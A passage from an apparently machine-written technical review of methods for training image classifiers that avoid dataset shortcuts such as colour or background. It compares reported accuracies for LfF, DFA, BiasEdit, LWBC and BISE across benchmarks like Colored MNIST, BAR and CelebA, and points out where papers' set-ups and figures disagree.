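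| SelecMix | 2.2% / 99.9% | 39.2% / 92.2% | 32.4% / 72.3% | 54.7% / 84.2% |
| DeNetDM | 0.0% / 100.0% | 49.1% / 99.1% | 17.0% / 95.4% | 21.7% / 94.8% |
| BiasEdit | 91.3% / 96.6% | 62.5% / 98.9% | 59.0% / 96.9% | 58.3% / 91.5% |

On Colored MNIST, all the existing methods learned colour and almost nothing else. The results on photographs are less clear-cut, because the shortcut is stronger in some images than in others. For example, a waterbird at the edge of a wooded pond probably has a higher f_B loss than one on open sea, so LfF would give it more weight. LfF gained 18 points on the conflicting Waterbirds images and lost 12 on the aligned ones. With BiasEnsemble, it did worse on aligned images than on conflicting ones, and its average was lower than that of ordinary training.

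BiasEdit, Seo and colleagues' own method, has no biased network. Information from outside the dataset takes its place. A vision-language model, which describes images in words, lists keywords for each training image. For each class, BiasEdit then looks for a keyword that meets two conditions:

- The class is more common among images with the keyword than in the whole dataset.
- Among the keywords that pass this test, it has the highest mutual information with the class, meaning that knowing whether the keyword applies removes the most uncertainty about the class.

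With two classes, mutual information alone can't match a keyword to a class, because "man" is as informative about "young" as about "old". Comparing how often the keyword appears in each class shows which one it goes with. On BFFHQ, the method picked "woman" for the young faces and "man" for the old ones.

An image-editing model then changes each photograph according to a written instruction, such as turning a young woman into a young man. It also makes edits that change the class, such as turning a young woman into an old one, and the new image gets the new label. An ordinary network then trains on the original and edited images. When Seo and colleagues trained on a random selection of these images no larger than the original dataset, average accuracy fell by less than five points on every dataset, so the gain doesn't come mainly from having more images.

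In fully aligned data, the shortcut and the target predict the label equally well, so BiasEdit needs the class name to tell them apart. It excludes the keyword for the class and treats the best remaining keyword as the shortcut, but that keyword could describe a real feature of the class. For the digit 1 in Colored MNIST, "thin" ranked third, behind two colours. If it had ranked first, the edits would have taught the network to ignore a useful feature of the digit.

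The results on photographs are modest in absolute terms. BFFHQ, Dogs & Cats and Waterbirds have two classes each, so random guessing would get about half the images right, and BiasEdit scored between 58% and 63% on images that conflict with the bias. On web photographs of doctors and nurses, with gender as the shortcut, it raised average accuracy from 68.20% to 70.71%.

### Weak, rare or absent shortcuts

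A reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper asked how LfF would behave on an unbiased training set and suggested that it might amount to focusing on hard examples. On balanced digits, f_B trained with GCE learns to classify digits because there is no easier cue. The images that are hard for f_B are then badly drawn or unusual ones.

Besides emphasising these images, the weights give f_D little training signal on the clear, ordinary sevens that f_B already classifies correctly, because an image's weighted loss cannot exceed f_B's loss on it.

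Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measured the cost. They describe a bias by two quantities. The magnitude applies to one value a of the bias attribute, such as the colour green:

magnitude(a) = Σ over classes y of P(y) ln [P(y) / P(y | a)].

The magnitude of an attribute value, such as a particular colour, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the class distribution in the whole dataset and the class distribution among images with that value. For ten equally common digits, a colour that goes with its digit 98% of the time has a magnitude of about 3.2. At 50% the magnitude is about 0.37, and for an uninformative colour it is zero. The prevalence is the share of images whose value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold. Images whose value has a magnitude below the threshold are bias-neutral, because the shortcut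 does not indicate a class for them.

The prevalence was 1 on the benchmarks that Kuang and colleagues examined. With a threshold of 0.1, it was only 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs. It was 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a set of scores that estimate whether convicted people will reoffend.

Kuang and colleagues also prove, for two attributes with two values each, that both values of a shortcut can be strongly biased only if the shortcut is about as common as the class it goes with. Suppose half of 1,000 photographs show men, and 20 photographs, all of men, contain a skateboard. A skateboard then identifies a man perfectly, but 49% of the other 980 photographs also show men, so the absence of a skateboard barely helps predict whether a photograph shows a man. High prevalence does occur in natural datasets. Kuang and colleagues note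 that gender and heavy makeup in CelebA follow the same pattern as the benchmarks.

LfF was trained on four versions of each synthetic dataset. In the strong version, each of ten colours or corruptions matches its class 98% of the time. In the rare version, only one does, and the other nine carry almost no information about the class. In the weak version, each of the ten matches its class half the time. The last version has no bias. The table shows accuracy on balanced test images and includes DiD, a remedy proposed in the same study.

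| Dataset | Shortcut | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble | LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Strong | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 68.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 89.1% |
| Colored MNIST | Weak | 91.7% | 69.7% | 83.5% | 91.1% |
| Colored MNIST | None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 84.1% | 93.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Strong | 35.4% | 39.0% | 36.6% | 41.5% |
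| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Rare | 65.1% | 54.1% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Weak | 64.3% | 55.4% | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | None | 67.9% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 57.3% |

On Colored MNIST, LfF scored between 63% and 70% regardless of the bias, while ordinary training ranged from 53% to 94%. LfF scored 11 points higher than ordinary training when the shortcut was strong and 22 to 27 points lower otherwise. A developer who applies LfF without knowing whether the data are biased therefore risks losing much more than the method might gain.

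When the shortcut is rare, about nine in ten images are neutral. Shape is the only cue to their class, so f_B learns shape, and f_D then gives little weight to the images it could learn the most about digits from. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that LfF did neglect the neutral images.

DiD ("Debias in Destruction") changes only f_B's training images. It cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which removes the shape but leaves the colour and texture. f_B can then learn very little from unbiased digits, so its loss stays close to 2.30, the loss from assigning equal probability to all ten digits. When f_D's loss on an image falls to 0.1, the image's weight is 0.96, so f_D trains almost as an ordinary network would.

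Kuang and colleagues tested DiD on LfF and DFA, which both train the biased network f_B with GCE. They also tested it on BiasEnsemble, which trains f_B with cross-entropy, and on *Just Train Twice*, where it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.13% to 81.63%. For language tasks, they shuffled words instead of patches.

DiD helped less on Corrupted CIFAR-10. On the unbiased version, LfF with DiD was still more than ten points behind ordinary training. Small patches probably still show fur, metal or sky, from which f_B can learn much of the target. Bahng and colleagues' patch-based classifier had the same problem on ImageNet.

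The remedy also makes some prior knowledge necessary again. Kuang and colleagues argue that a developer usually knows which features define the target, even when the shortcut is unknown. Shuffling suits cases where the target depends on shape and the shortcut doesn't. For a classifier of age with gender as the shortcut, shuffling the faces would probably hide much of the information about both.

### Several shortcuts at once

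Another reviewer asked Nam and colleagues how LfF would handle more than two attributes with several biases. Suppose a classifier must detect smiles, and most smiling people in the training set are young women while most of the others are older men, so gender and age are both shortcuts. If f_B learns only gender, it has a low loss on a smiling older woman, and she gets a small weight in the training of f_D although she conflicts with the age shortcut. Smiling men get large weights, but if most of them are young, age still predicts their label. f_D may then stop relying on gender but still rely on age.

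Seo and colleagues ran this test on a version of CelebA that they rebuilt to have both biases. The table compares accuracy on test images that share the training set's biases to accuracy in the worst group.

| Method | Equally biased test set | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.62% | 46.90% |
| LfF | 62.15% | 51.08% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 38.17% | 34.83% |
| DFA | 79.56% | 53.75% |
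| SelecMix | 79.81% | 50.41% |
| BiasEdit | 96.53% | 63.41% |

LfF gained four points in the worst group and lost 34 on the biased test set. With BiasEnsemble, it got most of the biased test images wrong, which is worse than guessing on a two-class task. A network that still relied on one of the two shortcuts would do well on these images, since both shortcuts usually agree with the label. The results look more like overcorrection, in which f_D learns to predict the opposite of the class the shortcuts indicate. Luo and colleagues warned of this for medical images. The results don't show whether f_B learned one shortcut or both.

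LfF also did worse than ordinary training on Ahn, Kim and Yun's dataset with seven shortcuts. Their method, which samples examples by gradient length, did far better there. It keeps a GCE-trained f_B, so it is the closest thing to a tested remedy within LfF's scheme.

BiasEdit achieved its higher worst-group score outside that scheme. Seo and colleagues took the two highest-ranked keywords for each class instead of one, and the method found "female" and "young" for smiling faces and "male" and "middle-aged" for non-smiling ones. Taking two keywords suited a dataset with two known biases, but a developer who didn't know how many shortcuts there were would have to guess.

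In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) train a biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead of GCE and cluster its internal features. They choose the number of clusters from the data, based on how well separated the clusters are, and use each image's cluster as its bias label. A second network learns to give dissimilar features to images in the same cluster, and similar features to images of the same class in different clusters.

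Young women and older women could in principle form separate clusters, a distinction that a single loss value per image can't represent. But the clusters reflect only the shortcuts the biased network has learned, and the method needs an unbiased validation set to tune the second network.

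## Results on Colored MNIST, BAR and other benchmarks

The papers that introduced LfF, DFA and LWBC, published from 2020 to 2022, each report large gains over ordinary training. Later papers often compare these figures in one table, but the comparison is fair only if the experiments used the same data, network, starting weights and rule for choosing the final version of the network, and often they did not.

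### Colored MNIST

Three papers report LfF scores on Colored MNIST at the same four levels of bias. Nam and colleagues tested the method in the original paper. Kim and colleagues reran LfF in 2021 as a baseline for DFA, and Lee and colleagues reran LfF and DFA in 2022 for BiasEnsemble. All three used a fully connected network with three hidden layers. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images.

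| Method | Paper | 95% aligned | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | LfF, 2020 | 77.63% | 62.29% | 50.34% | 35.34% |
| Ordinary training | DFA, 2021 | 82.17% | 65.86% | 52.09% | 35.19% |
| Ordinary training | BiasEnsemble, 2022 | 82.82% | 65.72% | 51.14% | 34.75% |
| LfF | LfF, 2020 | 85.39% | 80.48% | 74.01% | 63.39% |
| LfF | DFA, 2021 | 80.57% | 71.03% | 61.89% | 52.50% |
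| LfF | BiasEnsemble, 2022 | 89.65% | 84.18% | 76.81% | 63.55% |
| DFA | DFA, 2021 | 89.66% | 84.79% | 81.73% | 65.22% |
| DFA | BiasEnsemble, 2022 | 89.91% | 84.09% | 79.99% | 68.49% |

Across the three papers, the ordinary networks' scores differ by no more than about five points at any level, but LfF's differ by up to fifteen. When 95% of the images are aligned, LfF does worse than ordinary training in the 2021 rerun but about seven points better in the other two papers.

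DFA's advantage over LfF differs between reruns. At 99%, DFA leads by twenty points in its own paper and by three in the 2022 rerun, where LfF's accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.56 points. At 98% and 95%, the two methods score nearly the same in the 2022 rerun.

Differences in the training images probably don't explain the low LfF scores of 2021. Kim and colleagues trained on 55,000 digits instead of 60,000, and their 99% version has 491 conflicting images instead of 600. (The counts at all four levels are about a tenth below the nominal share, as would happen if recoloured digits were assigned any of the ten colours, including their own.) These differences make the task slightly harder, but their ordinary network did about as well as Nam and colleagues' or better. Lee and colleagues also used this dataset, and LfF reached 76.81% on it.

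A general error in the 2021 code is also unlikely, because Kim and colleagues also ran LfF on Nam and colleagues' two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 and got scores within 2.3 points of the originals at every level of bias.

The remaining difference is in the training settings for Colored MNIST. Nam and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for 100 passes through the data, or about 23,000 updates. Kim and colleagues used 0.01 on Colored MNIST but 0.001 on most versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the two sets of results agree. The tenfold higher rate could plausibly make f_B fit the conflicting images sooner.

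The 2022 rerun doesn't settle the question. Lee and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 for Colored MNIST but also say that they kept each baseline's default settings, so it is unclear which rate they used for LfF. They report each run's best test accuracy, which would hide a later decline. The learning rate is the most likely cause, followed by the stopping point, but none of the three papers tests either. Hwang and colleagues' rerun for SelecMix gave LfF 78.64% at the 99% level, which also supports the higher scores.

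LfF also beat two methods that use colour labels, Group DRO and REPAIR, at all four levels. At the 99% level, Nam and colleagues report 71.33% accuracy for Group DRO and 67.28% for REPAIR, which reweights the images so that the network's internal representation carries as little information as possible about the colour.

Colour labels could still be useful despite this result. Group DRO had to balance a hundred groups, and at 99% most of them contained only six or seven images, which a network can easily memorise. Sagawa and colleagues needed a much stronger penalty on large weights to make Group DRO work on CelebA, and Nam and colleagues don't mention such a penalty when describing their baseline.

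Some of the accuracies in the supplement can't be right. In the test with the least distinct colours, Nam and colleagues report 75.91% for LfF on the unbiased images and 68.03% on the conflicting ones. Since conflicting images make up nine tenths of the unbiased set, LfF would have needed about 147% accuracy on the remaining tenth. The main results in the table pass the same check.

### Corrupted CIFAR-10

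Corrupted CIFAR-10 also differs from paper to paper, because researchers choose ten corruptions from a longer list. Nam and colleagues built two versions. Kim and colleagues built a third for their main results. It mixes effects such as frost and changed brightness with two kinds of noise and two kinds of blur. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images when about 99% of the training images are aligned. Nam and colleagues measured the ordinary networks in the first two rows, and the rest of the figures come from the DFA paper.

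| Corruptions | Ordinary training | LfF | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues' first version | 22.72% | 41.54% | 44.43% |
| Nam and colleagues' second version | 20.71% | 42.32% | 43.64% |
| DFA paper's version | 25.82% | 33.07% | 36.49% |

LfF gains about twenty points on the first two versions and seven on the third. DFA beats LfF by one to three and a half points on all of them, so the choice of corruptions matters more than the choice between the two methods. Nam and colleagues also used a different network, ResNet-20, which is small and designed for CIFAR, while Kim and colleagues used the much larger ResNet-18.

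DFA is slightly better than LfF on the same images, even though its 36.49% in the later paper is lower than the 41.37% for LfF in the original paper.

### BFFHQ

BFFHQ consists of faces from FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr. The classifier has to tell young people (aged 10 to 29) from old people (aged 40 to 59). In the version that Kim and colleagues used, 19,104 training images show young women or old men, and 96 show young men or old women.

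All 1,000 test images conflict with the shortcut. In a two-class task, half of an unbiased test set would be aligned with it, and Kim and colleagues left those images out because a biased classifier could get them right and inflate its score. This means the test can't reveal a classifier that has learned to reverse the shortcut. For example, a network that called every man young and every woman old would score 100%.

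The table combines the DFA paper's results with Lee and colleagues' later ones, which cover larger shares of conflicting images.

| Method | 0.5% conflicting, DFA paper | 0.5% conflicting, 2022 rerun | 2% conflicting, 2022 rerun | 5% conflicting, 2022 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.87% | 55.64% | 69.00% | 82.88% |
| LfF | 62.20% | 65.19% | 73.08% | 79.80% |
| DFA | 63.87% | 62.08% | 69.92% | 80.68% |

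DFA scores higher than LfF in the paper that introduced DFA, but lower in the rerun and in Hwang and colleagues' tests. With 1,000 test images, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a difference of 1.7 points is weak evidence that either method is better.

Adding bias-conflicting images helped far more than using LfF or DFA. Ordinary training gained 27 points when the number of these images rose from 96 to 960, and with 960 it beat both methods.

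### How BAR was built

Nam and colleagues created BAR (Biased Action Recognition) because their other benchmarks either had artificial shortcuts or needed labels for the bias attribute. A classifier has to recognise one of six actions, and each action has a typical place:

- climbing on a rock wall
- diving underwater
- fishing on the surface of the water
- racing on a paved track
- throwing on a playing field
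- pole vaulting against the sky

"Learning from failure" collected the images for BAR from two research datasets and Google Image Search. It merged similar actions in the first dataset, imSitu; for example, "hurling", "pitching" and "flinging" all became "throwing". It removed drawings, images with a plain background, and images in which the person's gesture didn't match the action.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then sorted the images. They first judged whether each image clearly showed the action, then whether it showed the typical place, and finally drew a box around the part that identified the place. For fishing and vaulting, workers were told to report that they found no clue if water or sky filled less than 90% of the background. Images with the typical place went into the training set, and other valid images went into the test set.

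| Action | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 326 | 105 |
| Diving | 520 | 159 |
| Fishing | 163 | 42 |
| Racing | 336 | 132 |
| Throwing | 317 | 85 |
| Vaulting | 279 | 131 |
| Total | 1,941 | 654 |

BAR's training set has no conflicting images by design, although LfF assumes some exist. Nam and colleagues say LfF helps on BAR by making the network train on relatively hard images. These are probably images where the place is less prominent, so BAR tests whether the method can use small differences in the strength of a shortcut.

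The BAR test images also differ from the conflicting digits in Colored MNIST, whose colour points to a wrong answer. A photo of a pole vaulter in an indoor arena shows none of the six typical places, so the setting may not suggest any of the six actions. Nam and colleagues claim only that a majority of the test images conflict with the bias.

In some classes, the action itself differs between the training and test images. According to the LWBC paper by Kim and colleagues, most training images of diving show scuba divers or people falling into water against a blue background, whereas the test images show people diving from platforms and springboards. A network that recognised divers by their masks and air tanks would fail on the test images even if it had not used the background.

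### Why the BAR scores disagree

Nam and colleagues report accuracies on the BAR test set of 51.85% for ordinary training, 59.74% for ReBias and 62.98% for LfF. The ordinary network was unstable on climbing, where it scored 59.05% with a standard deviation of 17.48 points over three runs, against 79.36% for LfF. Climbing alone accounts for about three of LfF's eleven points of improvement over ordinary training. On throwing, the hardest class with complete figures, LfF raised accuracy only from 28.62% to 33.72%, or about four images.

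Kim and colleagues list much lower scores in the LWBC paper: 35.32% for ordinary training, 48.15% for LfF and 52.31% for DFA. They don't say where these baseline figures come from.

The table compares the set-ups. The starting weights in the second row are an inference from the low score of the ordinary network.

| Set-up | Training images | Conflicting images in training | Starting weights | Ordinary training | LfF | DFA |
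|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF paper, 2020 | 1,941 | None by design | Pretrained | 51.85% | 62.98% | – |
| LWBC paper, 2022 | About 1,760 | About 1% | Probably random | 35.32% | 48.15% | 52.31% |
| BiasEnsemble paper, 2022 | 1,775 | 14 | Pretrained | 70.55% | 70.16% | 70.33% |
| BiasEnsemble paper, 2022 | 1,846 | 85 | Pretrained | 82.53% | 82.95% | 83.13% |

Scores for ordinary training range from 35% to 83% on a dataset with the same name. The gap between the first two rows is probably due mainly to the starting weights. Fewer than 2,000 photographs is very little data for training a ResNet-18 from scratch, whereas a pretrained network already recognises many objects and textures.

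The first and third rows both start from pretrained weights, yet their ordinary networks differ by almost nineteen points. Lee and colleagues added 14 conflicting images to the training set. These presumably came from the original test set, since the original training set had none. They also used a tenth of Nam and colleagues' learning rate, trained for 50,000 updates instead of about 700, and reported the best test accuracy of each run. Their paper doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

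LfF beat ordinary training by eleven to thirteen points in the first two set-ups, did slightly worse in the third, and beat it by 0.4 points in the fourth. Either the pretrained network, trained long enough, no longer relies much on the place, or using the test set to choose the best moment of each run helped the ordinary network as much as LfF. Adding 71 more conflicting photographs raised the ordinary network's accuracy by twelve points, far more than LfF or DFA did in that paper.

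### What the self-supervised features contribute

LWBC scores 62.03% on BAR, 27 points above ordinary training, but about 96% of that gain comes from the frozen self-supervised features on which it trains its classifiers. Kim and colleagues also tested ordinary training on those features, and it reached 60.88%. The committee of classifiers therefore adds 1.15 points, or seven to eight images if the test set kept its original size. The standard deviations of the two scores are 0.80 and 0.74 points.

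The term "self-supervised" is only partly accurate for BAR, because the self-supervised training started from a network already trained on ImageNet's class-labeled photographs. Kim and colleagues don't report how the ImageNet weights alone would perform on BAR, so the effect of the extra self-supervised training is unknown.

They ran the same comparison on CelebA, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-9 (the nine-class subset, where texture is the suspected shortcut) and NICO, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animal in different contexts, such as grass or snow. NICO's training set covers seven contexts per animal in unequal numbers, and its test set adds three new ones.

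| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | LfF | Ordinary training on self-supervised features | LWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, conflicting images | 35.32% | 48.15% | 60.88% | 62.03% |
| NICO, test set | 42.61% | 40.18% | 52.24% | 52.84% |
| ImageNet-9, unbiased | 88.8% | 85.0% | 93.18% | 93.04% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 24.6% | 34.21% | 35.97% |
| CelebA hair colour, unbiased | 70.25% | 84.24% | 80.48% | 88.90% |
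| CelebA heavy makeup, unbiased | 62.00% | 66.20% | 66.30% | 70.29% |

On NICO and ImageNet-9, the committee changes accuracy by less than a point. On ImageNet-A, the features add about nine points and the committee adds another 1.76. The committee contributes about as much as the features only on CelebA.

Kim and colleagues ran LfF's official code on NICO and ImageNet-9, and it did worse than ordinary training on both. This fits Kuang and colleagues' finding that LfF hurts performance when the shortcut is weak or covers only part of the data. Each animal class in NICO appears in seven contexts, so no single background identifies it as reliably as a colour identifies a digit in Colored MNIST.

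Better features don't help every method. Kim and colleagues also applied *Just Train Twice* to the self-supervised features on CelebA, tuning the length of the first training run and the size of the weight. Its worst-group accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 85.5% for LWBC on the same features and 81.1% for *Just Train Twice* with a fully trained ResNet-50. LWBC's advantage on CelebA therefore doesn't come from better features alone.

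### CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 portraits with labels for 40 attributes. Nam and colleagues trained classifiers on 162,770 of them to predict either blond hair or heavy makeup, with gender as the shortcut in both tasks. The table lists accuracy separately for images that conflict with the shortcut and images that align with it. The aligned accuracy can be calculated from the other two measures, since unbiased accuracy is the average of the conflicting and aligned accuracies.

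| Target | Method | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Ordinary training | 87.98% | 52.52% | 70.25% |
| Hair colour | LfF | 87.24% | 81.24% | 84.24% |
| Hair colour | Group DRO, with gender labels | 87.46% | 83.40% | 85.43% |
| Heavy makeup | Ordinary training | 90.25% | 33.75% | 62.00% |
| Heavy makeup | LfF | 86.92% | 45.48% | 66.20% |
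| Heavy makeup | Group DRO, with gender labels | 79.52% | 50.24% | 64.88% |

LfF's strongest result on natural photographs was in the hair colour task. There, LfF gained almost 29 points on the conflicting images, lost less than one on the aligned ones, and came within about a point of a method that uses gender labels. On Colored MNIST, LfF's gains came with a large loss on aligned images. In the makeup task, LfF still got most of the conflicting images wrong. Group DRO, which targets the worst group, did better on them but lost more elsewhere.

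The LWBC paper combines these figures with its own, and a second CelebA comparison in that paper mixes two measures. It gives an ordinary ResNet-50 an "unbiased" accuracy of 95.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%. An average over the four groups could not exceed 86.8% even if the network classified every image in the other three correctly, so the 95.6% must be the plain average over a test set in which the rare group has little weight. The worst-group figures that Kim and colleagues report are therefore safer for comparing the methods. They are 70.6% for LfF, 81.1% for *Just Train Twice*, 85.5% for LWBC and 88.5% for Group DRO, though LWBC uses the smaller ResNet-18 and the others a ResNet-50.

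### How researchers chose settings and stopping points

LfF has few hyperparameters to tune. Nam and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on Colored MNIST, 200 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, 50 on CelebA and 90 on BAR. They report no rule for choosing the best checkpoint, and they tuned the hyperparameters on an ordinary network. They tested on CelebA's official validation images, which later researchers often use for tuning, so their scores and later ones may come from different images.

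Kim and colleagues set DFA's loss weights separately for each dataset, and on Corrupted CIFAR-10 they also vary them with the share of conflicting images. Two of the weights are 5 when that share is 1% or 2%, but 1 when it is 0.5% or 5%. A developer without bias labels doesn't know the share, and the weights follow no obvious rule for guessing the right setting.

Kim and colleagues tuned LWBC on BAR and CelebA by its accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images. The committee added little on NICO and ImageNet-9, where they used ordinary validation accuracy, which needs no bias labels.

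It is unclear how Kim and colleagues chose the settings for BAR. They set aside a tenth of the original training images for validation, but those images include no conflicting ones by design. Even if 1% of the validation images were conflicting, as in their own training set, there would be only about two, too few to choose among the 180 combinations of settings they searched. Either the validation set differed from the description or the choice was close to random.

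Lee and colleagues used the same BiasEnsemble settings on all datasets, which is closer to what a developer could do, but they used the test set to choose when to stop training.

A 2026 result shows how much the stopping rule can matter. *Bias In, Bias Out?* also tests BISE, its method for finding an unbiased subnetwork, on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a sensitive topic. Worst-group accuracy was 80.4% when an unbiased validation set was used to pick the subnetwork, and 67.9% when the researchers kept the last one. Ordinary training reached 59.6%, so picking the subnetwork with the validation set added 12.5 points, compared with 8.3 points from the rest of the method.

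### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Later papers report higher scores than those of LfF and DFA, but rarely under the same conditions. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, DeNetDM reached 91.19% on the conflicting test images in 2024, with network depths tuned on labelled validation data. Ahn and colleagues had already reached 98.35% in 2022 with a convolutional network and random colour changes, and LfF scored 96.88% in the same set-up. The highest score in the literature therefore depends more on the network and the image processing than on the debiasing method.

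On Corrupted CIFAR-10, *Bias In, Bias Out?* compares BISE with LfF and DFA. Its figures for LfF and DFA match those in the 2021 DFA paper to the second decimal at all four levels of bias, so they were almost certainly copied from it. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images, and the BISE figures are for its subnetwork after further training.

| Method | 95% aligned | 98% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
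| Ordinary training, DFA paper | 39.42% | 30.06% | 25.82% | 23.08% |
| Ordinary training, *Bias In, Bias Out?* | 47.18% | 33.42% | 26.89% | 22.03% |
| LfF | 50.27% | 39.91% | 33.07% | 28.57% |
| DFA | 51.13% | 41.78% | 36.49% | 29.95% |
| BISE with fine-tuning | 57.22% | 50.53% | 42.44% | 34.18% |

BISE leads at every level, but it uses bias labels and starts from ImageNet weights. At 95%, it beats DFA by six points, but the ordinary network in the BISE paper is already almost eight points better than the one in the DFA paper. At 99%, BISE's 42.44% is slightly below the 43.68% that SelecMix reached with LfF in 2022 without using bias labels in training.

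Without the further training, BISE is unreliable when conflicting images are rare. At 99%, it averaged 23.14%, below ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 11.42 points.

The same paper's results on BiasedMNIST, which has digits on coloured backgrounds, also show the risk of combining figures from different sources. It gives RUBi 43.0% accuracy when 99.5% of the training images are aligned and 90.4% when 99.7% are. Mucsányi and colleagues' textbook has these two numbers the other way round, apparently because somebody swapped two columns. The textbook's order makes more sense, because a stronger bias should lower accuracy.

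The reported accuracy of ordinary training also differs between sources. At 99.7%, *Bias In, Bias Out?* reports 66.1% for ordinary training and 63.7% for LfF, so LfF seems to do slight harm. In the textbook's comparison, ordinary training reaches only 33.4% at that level, and LfF would nearly double that accuracy.

The most informative recent figures come from Multi-Color MNIST, where the left and right sides of the background each have a colour that usually matches the digit. *Bias In, Bias Out?* reports accuracy separately for each combination of matching and non-matching colours.

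| Method | Both colours match the digit | Only the left matches | Only the right matches | Neither matches | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 97.2% | 30.3% | 5.2% | 58.2% |
| LfF | 99.6% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 52.0% |

The ordinary network relies mostly on the left colour, while LfF's network ignores it and relies on the right colour. Presumably f_B learned the left colour, so it failed on images with an unusual left side. The right colour still matched the digit in most of these images, so f_D could classify them without learning any shapes. When neither colour matches, both networks do worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. A method called VCBA has the highest mean in this comparison, 73.1%, but it classifies only 24.1% of the digits correctly when neither colour matches.
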